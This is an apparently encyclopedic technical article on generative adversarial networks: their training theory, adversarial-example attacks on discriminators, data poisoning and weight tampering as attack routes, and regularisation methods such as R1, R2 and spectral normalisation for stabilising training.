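# Adversarial vulnerabilities of generative adversarial networks

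## What is a GAN, and where can an attacker reach it?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning system that learns from a collection of examples, usually images, to produce similar ones. It has two neural networks: a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into a synthetic image, and a discriminator, which scores how real an image looks. Training uses these scores to improve the generator. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues at the Université de Montréal introduced the design in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), comparing the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Within three years, researchers were using GANs to sharpen low-resolution photographs, turn rough sketches into realistic scenes and convert aerial photographs into maps (Goodfellow, *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, 2017).

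### The game between the networks

Write G for the generator, D for the discriminator and z for the latent vector, the random numbers that G takes as input. D(x) is the probability that D assigns to image x being real. The two networks play for a single quantity, V, which D's training pushes up and G's training pushes down:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

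The first term is high when real images get scores near 1, and the second is high when generated images get scores near 0. Training alternates between D and G. The software takes a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones and adjusts D's weights one step to increase V. It then draws fresh latent vectors and adjusts G's weights one step to decrease V.

Suppose G stands still for a moment while D becomes as good as it can be. Let p_data be the density of real images and p_G the density of generated ones. At any image x, D's score contributes p_data(x) log D(x) + p_G(x) log(1 − D(x)) to the total. An expression of the form a log y + b log(1 − y) peaks at y = a/(a + b), so the best possible discriminator is

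$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_G(x)}$$

Where real images are three times as dense as generated ones the score is 0.75, and where the two are equally dense it is 0.5. Putting D* back into V gives

$$V(D^*,G) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_G)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far each of the two distributions is from an even mixture of both, and averages the two results. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the generator does best against a perfect discriminator by reproducing the data distribution exactly. D then outputs 0.5 for every input.

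This result is about distributions, but real training adjusts network weights. The proof that the game reaches this point also assumes that D reaches its optimum at every step. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged the gap and pointed to how well neural networks perform in practice.

For anyone thinking about attacks, the important part is the generator's update. By the chain rule, the gradient that changes G's weights θ is

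$$\nabla_\theta \log(1 - D(G(z))) = -\frac{1}{1 - D(G(z))}\;\nabla_x D(x)\Big|_{x=G(z)}\;\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial \theta}$$

The generator receives no real images during training. It receives only the slope of D at its own picture, which gives for each pixel the direction of change that would raise the score. The 2014 paper counted this as a possible advantage, because pieces of the training images are not copied directly into the generator's weights. It is also a weakness, because if the slope is wrong, the generator learns the wrong thing and has no other information about the data to correct the error.

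The gradient can also vanish. Early in training, D gives fakes scores near 0, where log(1 − D) is nearly flat as a function of D's raw output (before its conversion to a probability). If D gives a fake a score of 0.01, the gradient with respect to the raw output has a size of only 0.01. Most implementations therefore train G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same fixed point but a gradient of size 0.99 for the same fake.

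Two variants come up repeatedly in work on attacks, the Wasserstein GAN and the conditional GAN. The Wasserstein GAN replaces the Jensen-Shannon divergence with the Earth-Mover distance, which *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) informally describes as the least cost of moving probability mass from one distribution to the other. Its discriminator, called a critic, outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability. Training must limit the critic's Lipschitz constant, the most that its output can change per unit of change in the input. The original method was to clip the weights, and gradient penalties came later. A practical benefit, according to *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), is that the critic's loss tracks the visual quality of the images, whereas the corresponding estimate in an ordinary GAN can stay level or rise while the images improve. A conditional GAN feeds extra information,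 such as a class label, to both networks. Mirza and Osindero's *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) built and tested one on handwritten digits, where the label lets a user request a particular digit. The extra information can also be a whole photograph, as in image translation.

### Two meanings of "adversarial"

The "adversarial" in the name refers to the game, not to an attack. Goodfellow says that the term reflects the game theory used to analyse GANs, and that one could equally see the discriminator as a teacher sharing information with the generator. In machine-learning security, the word refers to an attack from outside. An adversarial example, for instance, is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. People confused the two meanings early enough that the conference version of *Generative Adversarial Nets* has a paragraph distinguishing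 them.

The simplest way to compute an adversarial example is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Here L is the network's loss, θ its weights and y the correct answer. The perturbation budget ε limits the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. Every pixel moves by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss.

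A very simple discriminator might multiply each of the 784 pixels in a 28 × 28 image by a weight, add up the results and convert the sum s into a probability that the image is real, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Suppose every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and a fake image gets s = −0.7, or a 33% probability of being real. If the attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 (an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 0.1), they add 0.1 where the weight is positive and subtract 0.1 where it is negative. Each change adds only 0.002 to s, but all 784 together add 1.57, which raises s to 0.87 and the probability to 70%. Random noise of ±0.1 per pixel would typically move s by only about 0.06, because most of the contributions cancel. The core of the argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* is that the effect of a perturbation aligned with the weights grows with the number of inputs, while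 the change to each input stays small.

Their experiments support this on a network close to the toy one. A logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% errors got 99% wrong when each pixel could change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 (an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.25). A deeper network trained on all ten digits got 89.4% wrong at the same budget, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A discriminator is a similar two-class classifier, so there is no reason to expect it to be immune.

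Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller stride α:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

The projection Π pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. On the linear toy model, PGD produces the same image as FGSM. On a curved loss, it usually raises the loss more because it recomputes the gradient at each step. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They take this as evidence that attacks relying only on gradients will rarely do much better.

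Both methods need the target's gradient, so they are white-box attacks. A black-box attacker can compute the perturbation on a substitute network and apply it to the target, which often works, but less reliably. Mądry and colleagues' best network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against white-box PGD and more than 64% against transferred attacks. That network had gone through adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples. Adversarial training is easily confused with GAN training because both are min-max problems. Li, Xia and colleagues (2020) note in *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training* that the inner maximisation varies the image in adversarial training and the discriminator's weights in a GAN.

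### Failing to settle, and settling in the wrong place

GANs often fail even without an attacker. The most familiar failure is mode collapse, in which the generator covers only a few of the kinds of data it should produce. According to Goodfellow, complete collapse is rare, but partial collapse is common, with many different latent vectors producing images that share the same colours and textures or show the same dog from different angles. One possible explanation is the order in which G and D are optimised. Simultaneous gradient descent does not guarantee that training behaves like the min-max problem in the theory rather than its max-min reverse. In the reversed problem, G is optimised against a fixed D, so it does best by mapping every z to the single image that D scores highest. D then learns to reject that image, G moves to another, and the cycle can continue indefinitely.

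Measuring such damage calls for a score, and most of the literature uses the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. An image classifier called Inception-v3 converts the real images, and 50,000 generated ones, into lists of features. The score then compares the two clouds of features by their means m and covariances C, with the subscript w marking the real images:

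$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m - m_w\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

In words, FID adds the squared distance between the two averages to a measure of how differently the two clouds spread out. A lower score is better. A generator that makes one excellent face over and over scores badly on the second part. When Heusel and colleagues replaced 25%, 50% and then 75% of a set of celebrity faces with unrelated photographs, FID rose each time, so the score does respond to contamination, though it has weaknesses.

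A deliberate disturbance can have either of two results, which call for different responses. One is that training fails to converge, so the networks keep undoing each other's progress or the images degenerate. The owner loses time and computing power and will normally notice the failure, but may not suspect an attack, because training can also fail this way without one. When Heusel and colleagues trained a standard GAN with a single learning rate for both networks, every run on the celebrity faces and on bedroom photographs diverged.

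The other result is that training converges on the wrong distribution. Suppose an attacker supplies a fraction q of the training images, drawn from a distribution p_bad. The images D is trained to accept as real then follow the mixture (1 − q)p_data + q·p_bad, and the derivation of the optimal discriminator still holds with this mixture in place of p_data. The ideal generator reproduces the mixture, and D settles at 0.5, as it would with clean data. With q = 0.05, one generated image in twenty comes from the attacker's distribution, yet the training losses look normal. FID may look normal too if the owner computes it against the same poisoned set.

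Falsified labels can also distort the target. Practitioners often train D towards 0.9 instead of 1 on real images, to curb overconfidence, and this merely scales D* down. If the target for fakes also moves, from 0 to some β, the optimal discriminator becomes

$$D^*(x) = \frac{0.9\,p_{\text{data}}(x) + \beta\,p_G(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_G(x)}$$

If the generator makes a kind of image a hundred times as often as it occurs in reality, that image scores about 0.009 with β = 0 and about 0.31 with β = 0.3. Goodfellow warns against raising β above 0 because it rewards the generator for samples that resemble the ones it already makes. An attacker with access to the labels could raise β on purpose.

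### Four points of entry

Training data is the easiest of the four to reach. Anyone who publishes pictures that a scraper will collect can add to it, and so can a data supplier or a contributor to a shared collection. None of them needs to know anything about the networks. But they usually control only a small share of the data, and whatever they add affects G only through D.

When one organisation trains a GAN on its own machines, it takes an insider or compromised training software to reach the discriminator's feedback. The feedback is much less protected when several parties train a model together and exchange gradients or scores over a network, because any participant can send false ones. This feedback is the only signal the generator receives, so an attacker who falsifies it can try to prevent the generator from converging or to misdirect it.

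After training, the attacker can no longer affect convergence and instead targets the finished generator. In image translation, the input is a photograph, so any user can supply a hostile one, as can whoever published the photograph. The latent vector z is harder to control because the software normally draws it at random. *The Devil is in the GAN* (Rawat, Levacher and Sinn, 2021) distinguishes attackers who control all of z, those who control some of its elements, those who know or set the random seed, and those who have no control. An attacker who gives away a generator can set the seed in the accompanying sample code, which many users will run unchanged.

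Whoever supplies the model can tamper with its weights. Training StyleGAN, a well-known generator of high-resolution faces, took up to 40 GPU-days, and Rawat and colleagues expect that organisations without such resources will download finished generators from public "model zoos", where an attacker can upload a corrupted one. Someone could also break into the server that hosts a genuine model and alter its weights slightly. *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (2020) considers this route for neural networks in general. The altered model performs as before on ordinary inputs, so the change is very hard to notice. Checking the inputs does not help either. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of attacks that slow networks down, points out that inputs can look entirely normal when the fault is in the model, and that removing the fault may take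 resource-intensive fine-tuning or retraining. An attacker can also flip individual bits in the memory of a running machine, but this requires physical access or a foothold on the same hardware.

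## What keeps the generator and the discriminator in balance?

GAN training can fail even without an attacker, because every change to one network alters the task of the other. The discriminator can become so accurate that its gradient gives the generator almost nothing to learn from, or remain so inaccurate that it accepts bad images. Two evenly matched networks can also oscillate around the solution without reaching it. The usual remedies also matter for security because they affect whether a small deliberate disturbance dies out or grows.

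### Two networks with one parameter each

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces the problem to an example small enough to solve by hand, called the Dirac-GAN. All the real data are at 0 on a number line. The generator ignores z and always outputs a single number, θ. The discriminator is a straight line through zero, D(x) = ψx. Here D is the raw score before it is converted to a probability, and a higher score still means "more real". The correct solution is θ = 0, which puts the fake data on top of the real data, and ψ = 0, which makes the discriminator flat.

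With the logistic loss of the original GAN, and writing σ(t) for 1/(1 + e^(−t)), one simultaneous training step of size h is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + h\,\sigma(\psi\theta)\,\psi, \qquad \psi \leftarrow \psi - h\,\sigma(\psi\theta)\,\theta$$

(Mescheder and colleagues give ψ the opposite sign, which doesn't change the results.) Near the solution σ(ψθ) is almost exactly 1/2, so each parameter moves by half the step size times the other parameter. If h = 0.1 and training starts at θ = 0.1 and ψ = 0, the first step lowers ψ to −0.005, which makes points on the right look less real, and the second moves θ left to 0.09975. After about 31 steps θ reaches the correct value, 0, but by then ψ is at its steepest, about −0.104, and the generator overshoots. The discriminator must then flatten and reverse its slope, and the generator overshoots again from the other side.

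In matrix form the linearised step is

$$\begin{pmatrix}\theta\\ \psi\end{pmatrix} \leftarrow \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.05\\ -0.05 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\theta\\ \psi\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 1 ± 0.05i. Their absolute value is √(1 + 0.05²) ≈ 1.00125, so a disturbance grows by that factor at each step. This small growth compounds. A full lap takes about 126 steps and ends 17% further out than it began, and after 1,000 steps the disturbance is 3.5 times its original size.

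Mescheder and colleagues proved that with simultaneous updates the distance from the solution increases at every step, whatever the learning rate. A smaller learning rate only slows the growth. With infinitely small steps the path is a perfect circle, and when the two networks take turns, as is usual in practice, the example settles into a stable cycle. Using separate learning rates for the two networks, as Heusel and colleagues proposed, did not help either. With the alternative generator loss that most implementations use, training does converge in the limit of infinitely small steps, but extremely slowly.

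### Damping the slope

Nothing in the example pulls the discriminator back to a flat line once the generator has the right answer. The gradient penalty R1 supplies that pull by adding a cost for steep slopes at real data to the discriminator's loss:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\right]$$

R2 is the same expression averaged over generated data. The number γ sets the strength. In the Dirac-GAN the slope is ψ everywhere, so R1 and R2 both equal γψ²/2, and each step now also subtracts hγψ from ψ. The eigenvalues of the direction in which the parameters move become

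$$\lambda = -\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - \frac{1}{4}}$$

For γ = 0.6 this gives −0.3 ± 0.4i. A step of size 0.1 therefore has eigenvalues 0.97 ± 0.04i, with absolute value 0.971, so in the long run a disturbance shrinks by about 3% per step. After 100 steps about 5% of it remains, whereas without the penalty it would have grown by 13%.

Too strong a penalty slows convergence. At γ = 1 the circling stops, but beyond that the penalty keeps the discriminator so flat that the generator hardly moves. A disturbance takes about 137 steps to halve at γ = 5, compared with 23 at γ = 0.6.

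For GANs in general, Mescheder and colleagues proved that training with R1 or R2 converges if it starts close enough to a solution and the learning rate is small enough. They assumed that the generator can reproduce the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any departure from it. They also trained GANs on photographs from all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on celebrity faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels. Training was stable with R1 but quickly led to mode collapse without a penalty.

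### The same game with poisoned data

The Dirac-GAN also shows what a penalty cannot do. Suppose an attacker moves a fraction p of the real data from 0 to some other point c. The generator's step stays the same, and the discriminator's becomes

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + h\left[\,p\,c\,\sigma(-\psi c) - \theta\,\sigma(\psi\theta) - \gamma\psi\,\right]$$

The generator stops changing only when ψ = 0. Both σ terms then equal 1/2, so the discriminator stops changing only when θ = pc, which doesn't depend on the penalty strength γ. If 5% of the data sit at c = 2, the penalty restores stability, but training settles at the wrong value, θ = 0.1.

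As with any poisoned mixture, the discriminator still ends at 0.5 everywhere, so its output doesn't reveal the poisoning. The poisoned game settles slightly faster than the clean one. With γ = 0.6, a disturbance is multiplied by 0.968 at each step, compared with 0.971 in the clean game, because data spread over two points add a little damping. With γ = 0, the clean game diverges, while a disturbance in the poisoned game is multiplied by about 0.9986 at each step and so still shrinks.

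There are also no data points, good or bad, at the resting point of 0.1. A linear discriminator can compare only the averages of the training data and the generated data, and 0.1 is the average of the poisoned training data. More capable networks would reproduce the whole mixture of good and bad points.

### Too strong and too weak

Natural images, however many are collected, fill very little of the space of possible pixel values, and a generator's images fill even less. A generator that turns 100 random numbers into a 64 × 64 colour image, which has 12,288 values, can reach only a thin surface in that space. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that when the real and generated images lie on two such surfaces that do not line up exactly, a perfect discriminator exists. It gives every real image a 1 and every fake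 a 0, apart from a negligible set where the surfaces cross, and its gradient is zero at almost all of these images. This is true however close the surfaces are, so the generator may be nearly right and still receive no gradient.

A real discriminator only approximates the perfect one. If it comes within ε of it in both value and slope (ε here is an approximation error, not a perturbation budget), the generator's gradient under the original loss is smaller than Mε/(1 − ε), where M bounds how strongly the generator's output responds to its weights. Arjovsky and Bottou tested this on DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN. They froze the generator after 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data and each time trained a new discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy went to 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations, even against the 25-pass generator, whose images were remarkably good. The generator's gradient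 shrank by up to five orders of magnitude within 4,000 iterations.

The alternative loss, in which the generator maximises log D(G(z)), avoids the vanishing gradient. In the same set-up, however, its gradients grew and became noisier as the discriminator improved, except when the GAN had already converged, and using them clearly lowered image quality in every case. Arjovsky and Bottou also showed that, against an optimal discriminator, this loss penalises the generator heavily for unrealistic images and very little for leaving out part of the data. That would explain why GANs tend to produce good images but drop modes.

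Weakening the discriminator is not enough by itself, because a weak discriminator gives the generator little useful feedback. In *Revisiting Diffusion Models*, Zheng and Yang (2025) compared five discriminators while converting a diffusion model, which normally builds an image by removing noise over many steps, into a one-step generator of CIFAR-10 images. Two versions of the StyleGAN2 discriminator, one untrained and one already trained in a GAN, led to collapse. The three built on networks pretrained for other image tasks worked, with FIDs between 2.21 and 4.04. They conclude that a discriminator can fail by being too strict or too weak. With the best discriminator, dropping data augmentation brought FID to 1.98, and adding a small R1 penalty brought it to 1.66.

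### Limiting the slope everywhere

Another way to restrain a strong discriminator is to bound its Lipschitz constant, as the Wasserstein GAN requires. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* replaced weight clipping with a penalty, and the resulting method is known as WGAN-GP:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\left[\left(\|\nabla_{\hat{x}} D(\hat{x})\| - 1\right)^2\right]$$

Each x̂ is a random point on the straight line between a real image and a generated one. On CIFAR-10, with the same optimiser, penalising the gradient at these points led to faster convergence and a better score than weight clipping. Training took longer to converge than DCGAN, but the score was steadier at the end.

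One drawback of WGAN-GP is that it pulls the slope towards 1, even when the generator is already right, whereas R1 pulls it towards 0. In the Dirac-GAN, the remaining slope keeps pushing θ away from 0, and Mescheder and colleagues found that WGAN-GP does not converge there. They acknowledged that it has worked well in practice and left the discrepancy to later research. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) also points out that the penalty acts only at the sampled points, so the discriminator can be steep in the large regions between and beyond them without being penalised.

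Spectral normalisation closes that gap by dividing each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any input. Three layers that each double the difference between two inputs can together multiply it by eight, but after normalisation they cannot enlarge it at all, provided the functions between the layers do not stretch it either. This bound holds for every input, including those an attacker makes, but it can also be too tight. *Reweighting Adversarial Networks for Unbinned Unfolding* (2026), which uses a Wasserstein critic to correct physics measurements for distortion, tried both methods and kept only the gradient penalty because spectral normalisation made the results worse.

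### R3GAN and the need for both penalties

A stable game can still drop modes. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, tried to solve both problems with one loss, and called the resulting model R3GAN. They began with a relativistic loss from earlier work, which scores each fake against a real image instead of on its own:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\left[\log \sigma\big(D(x) - D(G(z))\big)\right]$$

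The discriminator increases this quantity and the generator decreases it. Under the classic loss, a single boundary may separate all the real images from all the fakes, and the generator can then do well by moving every fake just across the boundary at the nearest spot. Under the relativistic loss, each fake must compete with a particular real image, so there is in effect a boundary near each real image, and clustering the fakes in one spot no longer helps the generator. Earlier theoretical work that Huang and colleagues cite found that the classic loss has exponentially many bad local minima in which the fakes cluster this way, and that the relativistic loss has none.

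Gradient descent may not reach a good minimum even when the loss has no bad ones. In the Dirac-GAN, the discriminator always gives real data a score of 0, so the relativistic loss differs from the classic one only by a constant, and training circles exactly as before. Huang and colleagues proved that training with the relativistic loss does not always converge without regularisation, and that adding either R1 or R2 makes it converge locally, under assumptions similar to those used in 2018.

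They then trained a small network on StackedMNIST, a set of images that each combine three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 equally common combinations. They used a separate digit classifier to count how many of these combinations the generator produced.

| Loss | R1 and R2 | R1 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic | 1,000 combinations | diverged |
| Classic | 693 combinations | diverged |

The theorem covers only training that is already near a solution, so the divergence under R1 alone does not contradict it. Early in training, the fakes are far from the real data, and a powerful discriminator can be flat at every real image but extremely steep at the fakes. The Dirac-GAN cannot show this because its discriminator is a straight line, with the same slope everywhere. In the failed runs, the gradient on fake images exploded, and no value of γ from 0.1 to 100 prevented this in the relativistic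 version. R2 penalizes the discriminator's gradient on those fake images.

Training with R1 alone is sometimes stable. The 2018 ImageNet experiments and the StyleGAN series used it, and Huang and colleagues used it to stably train a StyleGAN2 stripped of its special features. Switching that network to the new loss improved its FID on face photographs only from 12.46 to 11.65, and modernising the architecture then lowered it to 7.05. The new loss mattered mainly because it made the architectural changes possible. With full training, the final model reached 2.75 on 256 × 256 faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. Its largest ImageNet test was at 64 × 64 pixels, and Huang and colleagues had not yet tried text-to-image generation.

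### Discriminators with billions of parameters

The instability of GAN training has reappeared in efforts to speed up diffusion models. A multi-step model can take minutes to make a few seconds of high-resolution video, so developers use a GAN loss to turn it into a one-step generator. Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, did this with a generator and a discriminator of about 8 billion parameters each. Their generator makes two seconds of 1280 × 720 video in a single step. Starting adversarial training directly from the diffusion model led to collapse, so they first trained a blurry one-step version with a different method, but the discriminator was still prone to collapse.

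R1 would have been the natural remedy, but it requires the gradient of a gradient, which the software for training very large networks did not support. Lin and colleagues approximated it by adding slight random noise n to real data and penalising any change in the score:

$$\left(D(x) - D(x + n)\right)^2$$

For small noise n with standard deviation s, the score changes by about n·∇D(x), so the penalty averages roughly s²‖∇D(x)‖², which is R1 up to a constant. In a run without the penalty, the discriminator's loss fell quickly to almost zero and the generator produced plain coloured plates. This is the failure Arjovsky and Bottou had described eight years earlier, now in a far larger model. With the penalty, the loss stayed above zero and training worked, but the image model's quality peaked after about 350 generator updates and then began to fall.

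Later systems build on this recipe. *SeedVR2* (2025), a one-step video restorer, added a matching approximation of R2 and reported training for thousands of iterations without mode collapse. *Stable Audio 3* (2026) uses a relativistic discriminator to make a one-step audio generator. *AgentGarten* (2026) calculates R1 and R2 exactly. When most of the discriminator is a frozen pretrained network, this takes only one backward and one forward pass through the frozen part.

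The most detailed recent evidence on balance comes from *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026), which converted the text-to-image model SDXL into a one-step generator using only a GAN loss. Its discriminator combines a frozen image encoder with a small trainable scoring network. Training collapsed when the scoring network was a standard Transformer, but succeeded with a Transformer of about the same size that had spectral normalisation and limits on its attention layers, reaching an FID of 14.54.

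But training later began to oscillate and get worse. The discriminator received the encoder's features through a fixed random mixing, and Li and colleagues suspected that both networks had adapted to that particular mixing. When they swapped in a new one, the average gap between real and fake scores fell from about 5 to about 0, so the discriminator's apparent ability to separate real from fake images did not carry over to other mixings. Redrawing the mixing every 5,000 steps lowered the best FID to 12.08 and prevented the late decline. Data augmentation, the standard remedy for an overfitted discriminator, had hardly affected that decline.

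R1 itself can also miss steep slopes. This discriminator gives many scores per image, which are usually averaged before the slope is measured. If changing a pixel raises one score at a rate of 3 and lowers another at the same rate, the average does not change and the penalty is zero, even though both scores are steep. Li and colleagues penalised the slope of every score separately, which brought FID down to 11.03. The noise approximation gave 14.49 in the same test, so it performed worse than the exact penalty.

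Li and colleagues also varied the size of the frozen encoder. The medium encoder gave an FID of 12.08, the small one 15.14 and the large one 16.33. They attribute these differences to the balance between the generator and the discriminator, and say their method improves that balance but does not fully solve the problem.

The effect of R1 can also depend on what it is combined with. *EmbeddGAN* (2026), a GAN that compares images through a separate embedding network, had an FID of 70.22 on celebrity faces without R1 or scaling its embeddings to a fixed length. R1 alone improved the FID to 54.29 and scaling alone worsened it to 179.21, but using both improved it to 29.29.

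### When data are scarce

Training settings that keep the generator and discriminator balanced on a large dataset can fail on a small one. In *Beyond Data Scarcity*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained R3GAN on about 3,600 images of human embryos in early cell division. They began with the schedule for large face datasets, in which the penalty weight γ starts at 150 and soon drops to 15. The discriminator overpowered the generator, and FID stalled at around 259. They attribute this to the discriminator memorising the few training images early on, just as the penalty was weakening.

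They therefore reversed the schedule, so that the penalty grew as the risk of memorisation did. In otherwise similar runs, the best FID was 70 with a falling γ, 66.7 with a fixed one and 60.0 with a rising one. The final version raised γ from only 5 to 40, trained for longer and used more augmentation, and it reached 36. Several settings changed together and most configurations were run only once, so the experiments do not show how much of the improvement came from γ. In *Bridging GANs and Bayesian Neural Networks via Partial Stochasticity*, Filippone and Linhard (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect overfitting. They show that GAN training resembles fitting a model by maximum likelihood, which has no built-in protection against overfitting unless noise or penalties are added.

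Pan and colleagues wanted the images to train a classifier that had too few examples of the brief three-cell stage. After they added 2,000 synthetic examples, the share of real three-cell embryos it recognised in the test set rose from 6% to 69%. The classifier also mislabelled more embryos as three-cell, and the share of its three-cell labels that were correct fell from 80% to 52%.

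## How does a generator mislead its own discriminator?

A generator can raise its score by making its pictures more like the real ones, or by adding a faint pattern that no person would notice but that lines up with the discriminator's weights, as an adversarial example does. The discriminator's gradient mixes the two. Between 2018 and 2020, several research groups argued that this mixing is one reason GAN training is unstable, and proposed adversarial training of the discriminator as a remedy. They worked with images no larger than 128 × 128 pixels.

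### One gradient with two uses

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial symmetric GANs*, derive the problem from a single training step. Let g be the gradient of the game's value V with respect to the pixels of a fake image G(z), and let J be the matrix ∂G(z)/∂θ, which gives the response of each pixel to each of the generator's weights. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weights is Jᵀg, so a step of size η changes the weights by −ηJᵀg. To first order, the picture made from the same z then changes by J times that amount:

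$$G_{\theta'}(z) \approx G_\theta(z) - \eta\, J J^{\top} g$$

An attacker who wanted to pass the fake off as real would compute the same g and change the pixels by −ε·sign(g). Both this change and the generator's step lower V and so raise the fake's score. To first order, the generator's step can never lower the score, because the product of g with JJᵀg is ‖Jᵀg‖², which is at least zero. When η is small, the new picture therefore nearly meets the definition of an adversarial example, since it is a slightly altered copy of the old one that the discriminator scores as more real.

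The difference lies in the factor JJᵀ, which restricts the generator to changes that its weights can produce. For example, a generator with a single weight a could be trained against the simple discriminator, which has 784 pixel weights, half of them +0.02 and half −0.02. If a controls the brightness of the whole picture, raising it adds the same amount to every pixel. The pixel weights sum to zero, so the discriminator's raw score stays the same and the generator gets no gradient. But if a controls the strength of a pattern that is +1 where the pixel weight is positive and −1 where it is negative, raising a by 0.1 makes the same change as the FGSM attack on this discriminator. The fake then scores much higher, although it looks no more like a digit.

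A real generator has millions of weights and can produce many such patterns. But it uses the same weights for every latent vector, and each training step averages gradients over a batch, so a pattern that fools the discriminator on only one image will tend to cancel out. The derivation shows that a generator can learn adversarial noise, but how much it learns has to be measured by experiment.

### Adversarial training on real images

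Ordinary GAN training partly corrects this problem, because in the next round the discriminator sees the altered fakes labelled as fake and learns to reject them. Liu and colleagues therefore describe an ordinary GAN as doing adversarial training on fake images but not on real ones. The generator keeps supplying new fakes, but the real images come from a limited set and are never altered.

They showed the resulting weakness with FGSM. An attack with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 1/255 cut a standard discriminator's accuracy on real images from 98% to 50%. Their discriminators take pixel values from −1 to 1, so this budget is half of one brightness level in an ordinary digital photograph. The standard discriminator's gradient on photographs of faces looked like noise when plotted. After adversarial training on real images, the gradient showed the outlines of faces, and accuracy under the same attack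 was 93%.

Their method, AS-GAN, adds one step to each round of training. After the usual discriminator update, the software reuses the gradient it has just computed to shift each real image in the direction that makes it score as less real:

$$\hat{x} = x - \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x V)$$

It then updates the discriminator again, with the shifted images still labelled as real, and leaves the generator's update unchanged. This improved a DCGAN's FID from 28.05 to 25.50 on CIFAR-10 and from 20.45 to 10.90 on celebrity faces. For a larger network trained on bedroom photographs, the FID fell from 175.70, effectively a failed run, to 45.96. Adding spectral normalisation lowered it to 8.00.

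On CIFAR-10, perturbation budgets between 0.5/255 and 3/255 helped, while a stronger perturbation made the results worse than no adversarial training at all. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator learning to accept degraded pictures as real. Replacing FGSM with four steps of PGD improved the FID only to 24.99 and raised the time per pass through the data from 26 to 42 seconds.

A first-order expansion shows what the extra step does to the discriminator. For a small ℓ∞ budget, the worst case for a real image is

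$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \log D(x - \delta) \approx \log D(x) - \varepsilon\, \|\nabla_x \log D(x)\|_1$$

The second term penalizes the slope at real images, pulling it towards zero as R1 does, but it adds up the absolute slopes instead of their squares. It also applies to log D, whose slope is (1 − D) times that of the raw score. If D is 0.99 for a real image, the penalty counts only a hundredth of the raw slope, whereas R1 as defined for the raw score would count all of it. The similarity to gradient penalties would also explain why adding the method to WGAN-GP, which already has one, improved FID only from 37.22 to 36.62.

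### An attack with a moving target

Li, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Direct Adversarial Training*, attack both real and fake images. They first measured how easily a discriminator can be fooled. They counted an attack as successful once an altered fake image's score came within 0.02 of a real image's score, or vice versa. On a DCGAN trained on handwritten digits, whose generator had not yet converged, PGD needed an average of 3.2 steps for a fake image and 3.88 for a real one.

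They also measured how common such weak points are in GANs trained on CIFAR-10. They set the threshold in their definition of an adversarial example to 0.1, then calculated the percentage of generated images that had one nearby, averaged over three runs. The percentage was low and steady with Direct Adversarial Training (DAT) and clearly higher without it.

An attack on a classifier has a fixed aim, because the correct label of a picture never changes. A discriminator's outputs drift during training. They start far apart for real and fake images and ideally meet at 0.5. DAT therefore aims each attack at the current average score of the other side. Write D for the raw score and g(D) = log σ(D) for the term that the discriminator maximises on real images, and let c be the average of g(D) over the fakes in the batch. The perturbation of a real image x is

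$$\delta(x) = -\varepsilon\, \nabla_x \left|\, g(D(x)) - c \,\right|$$

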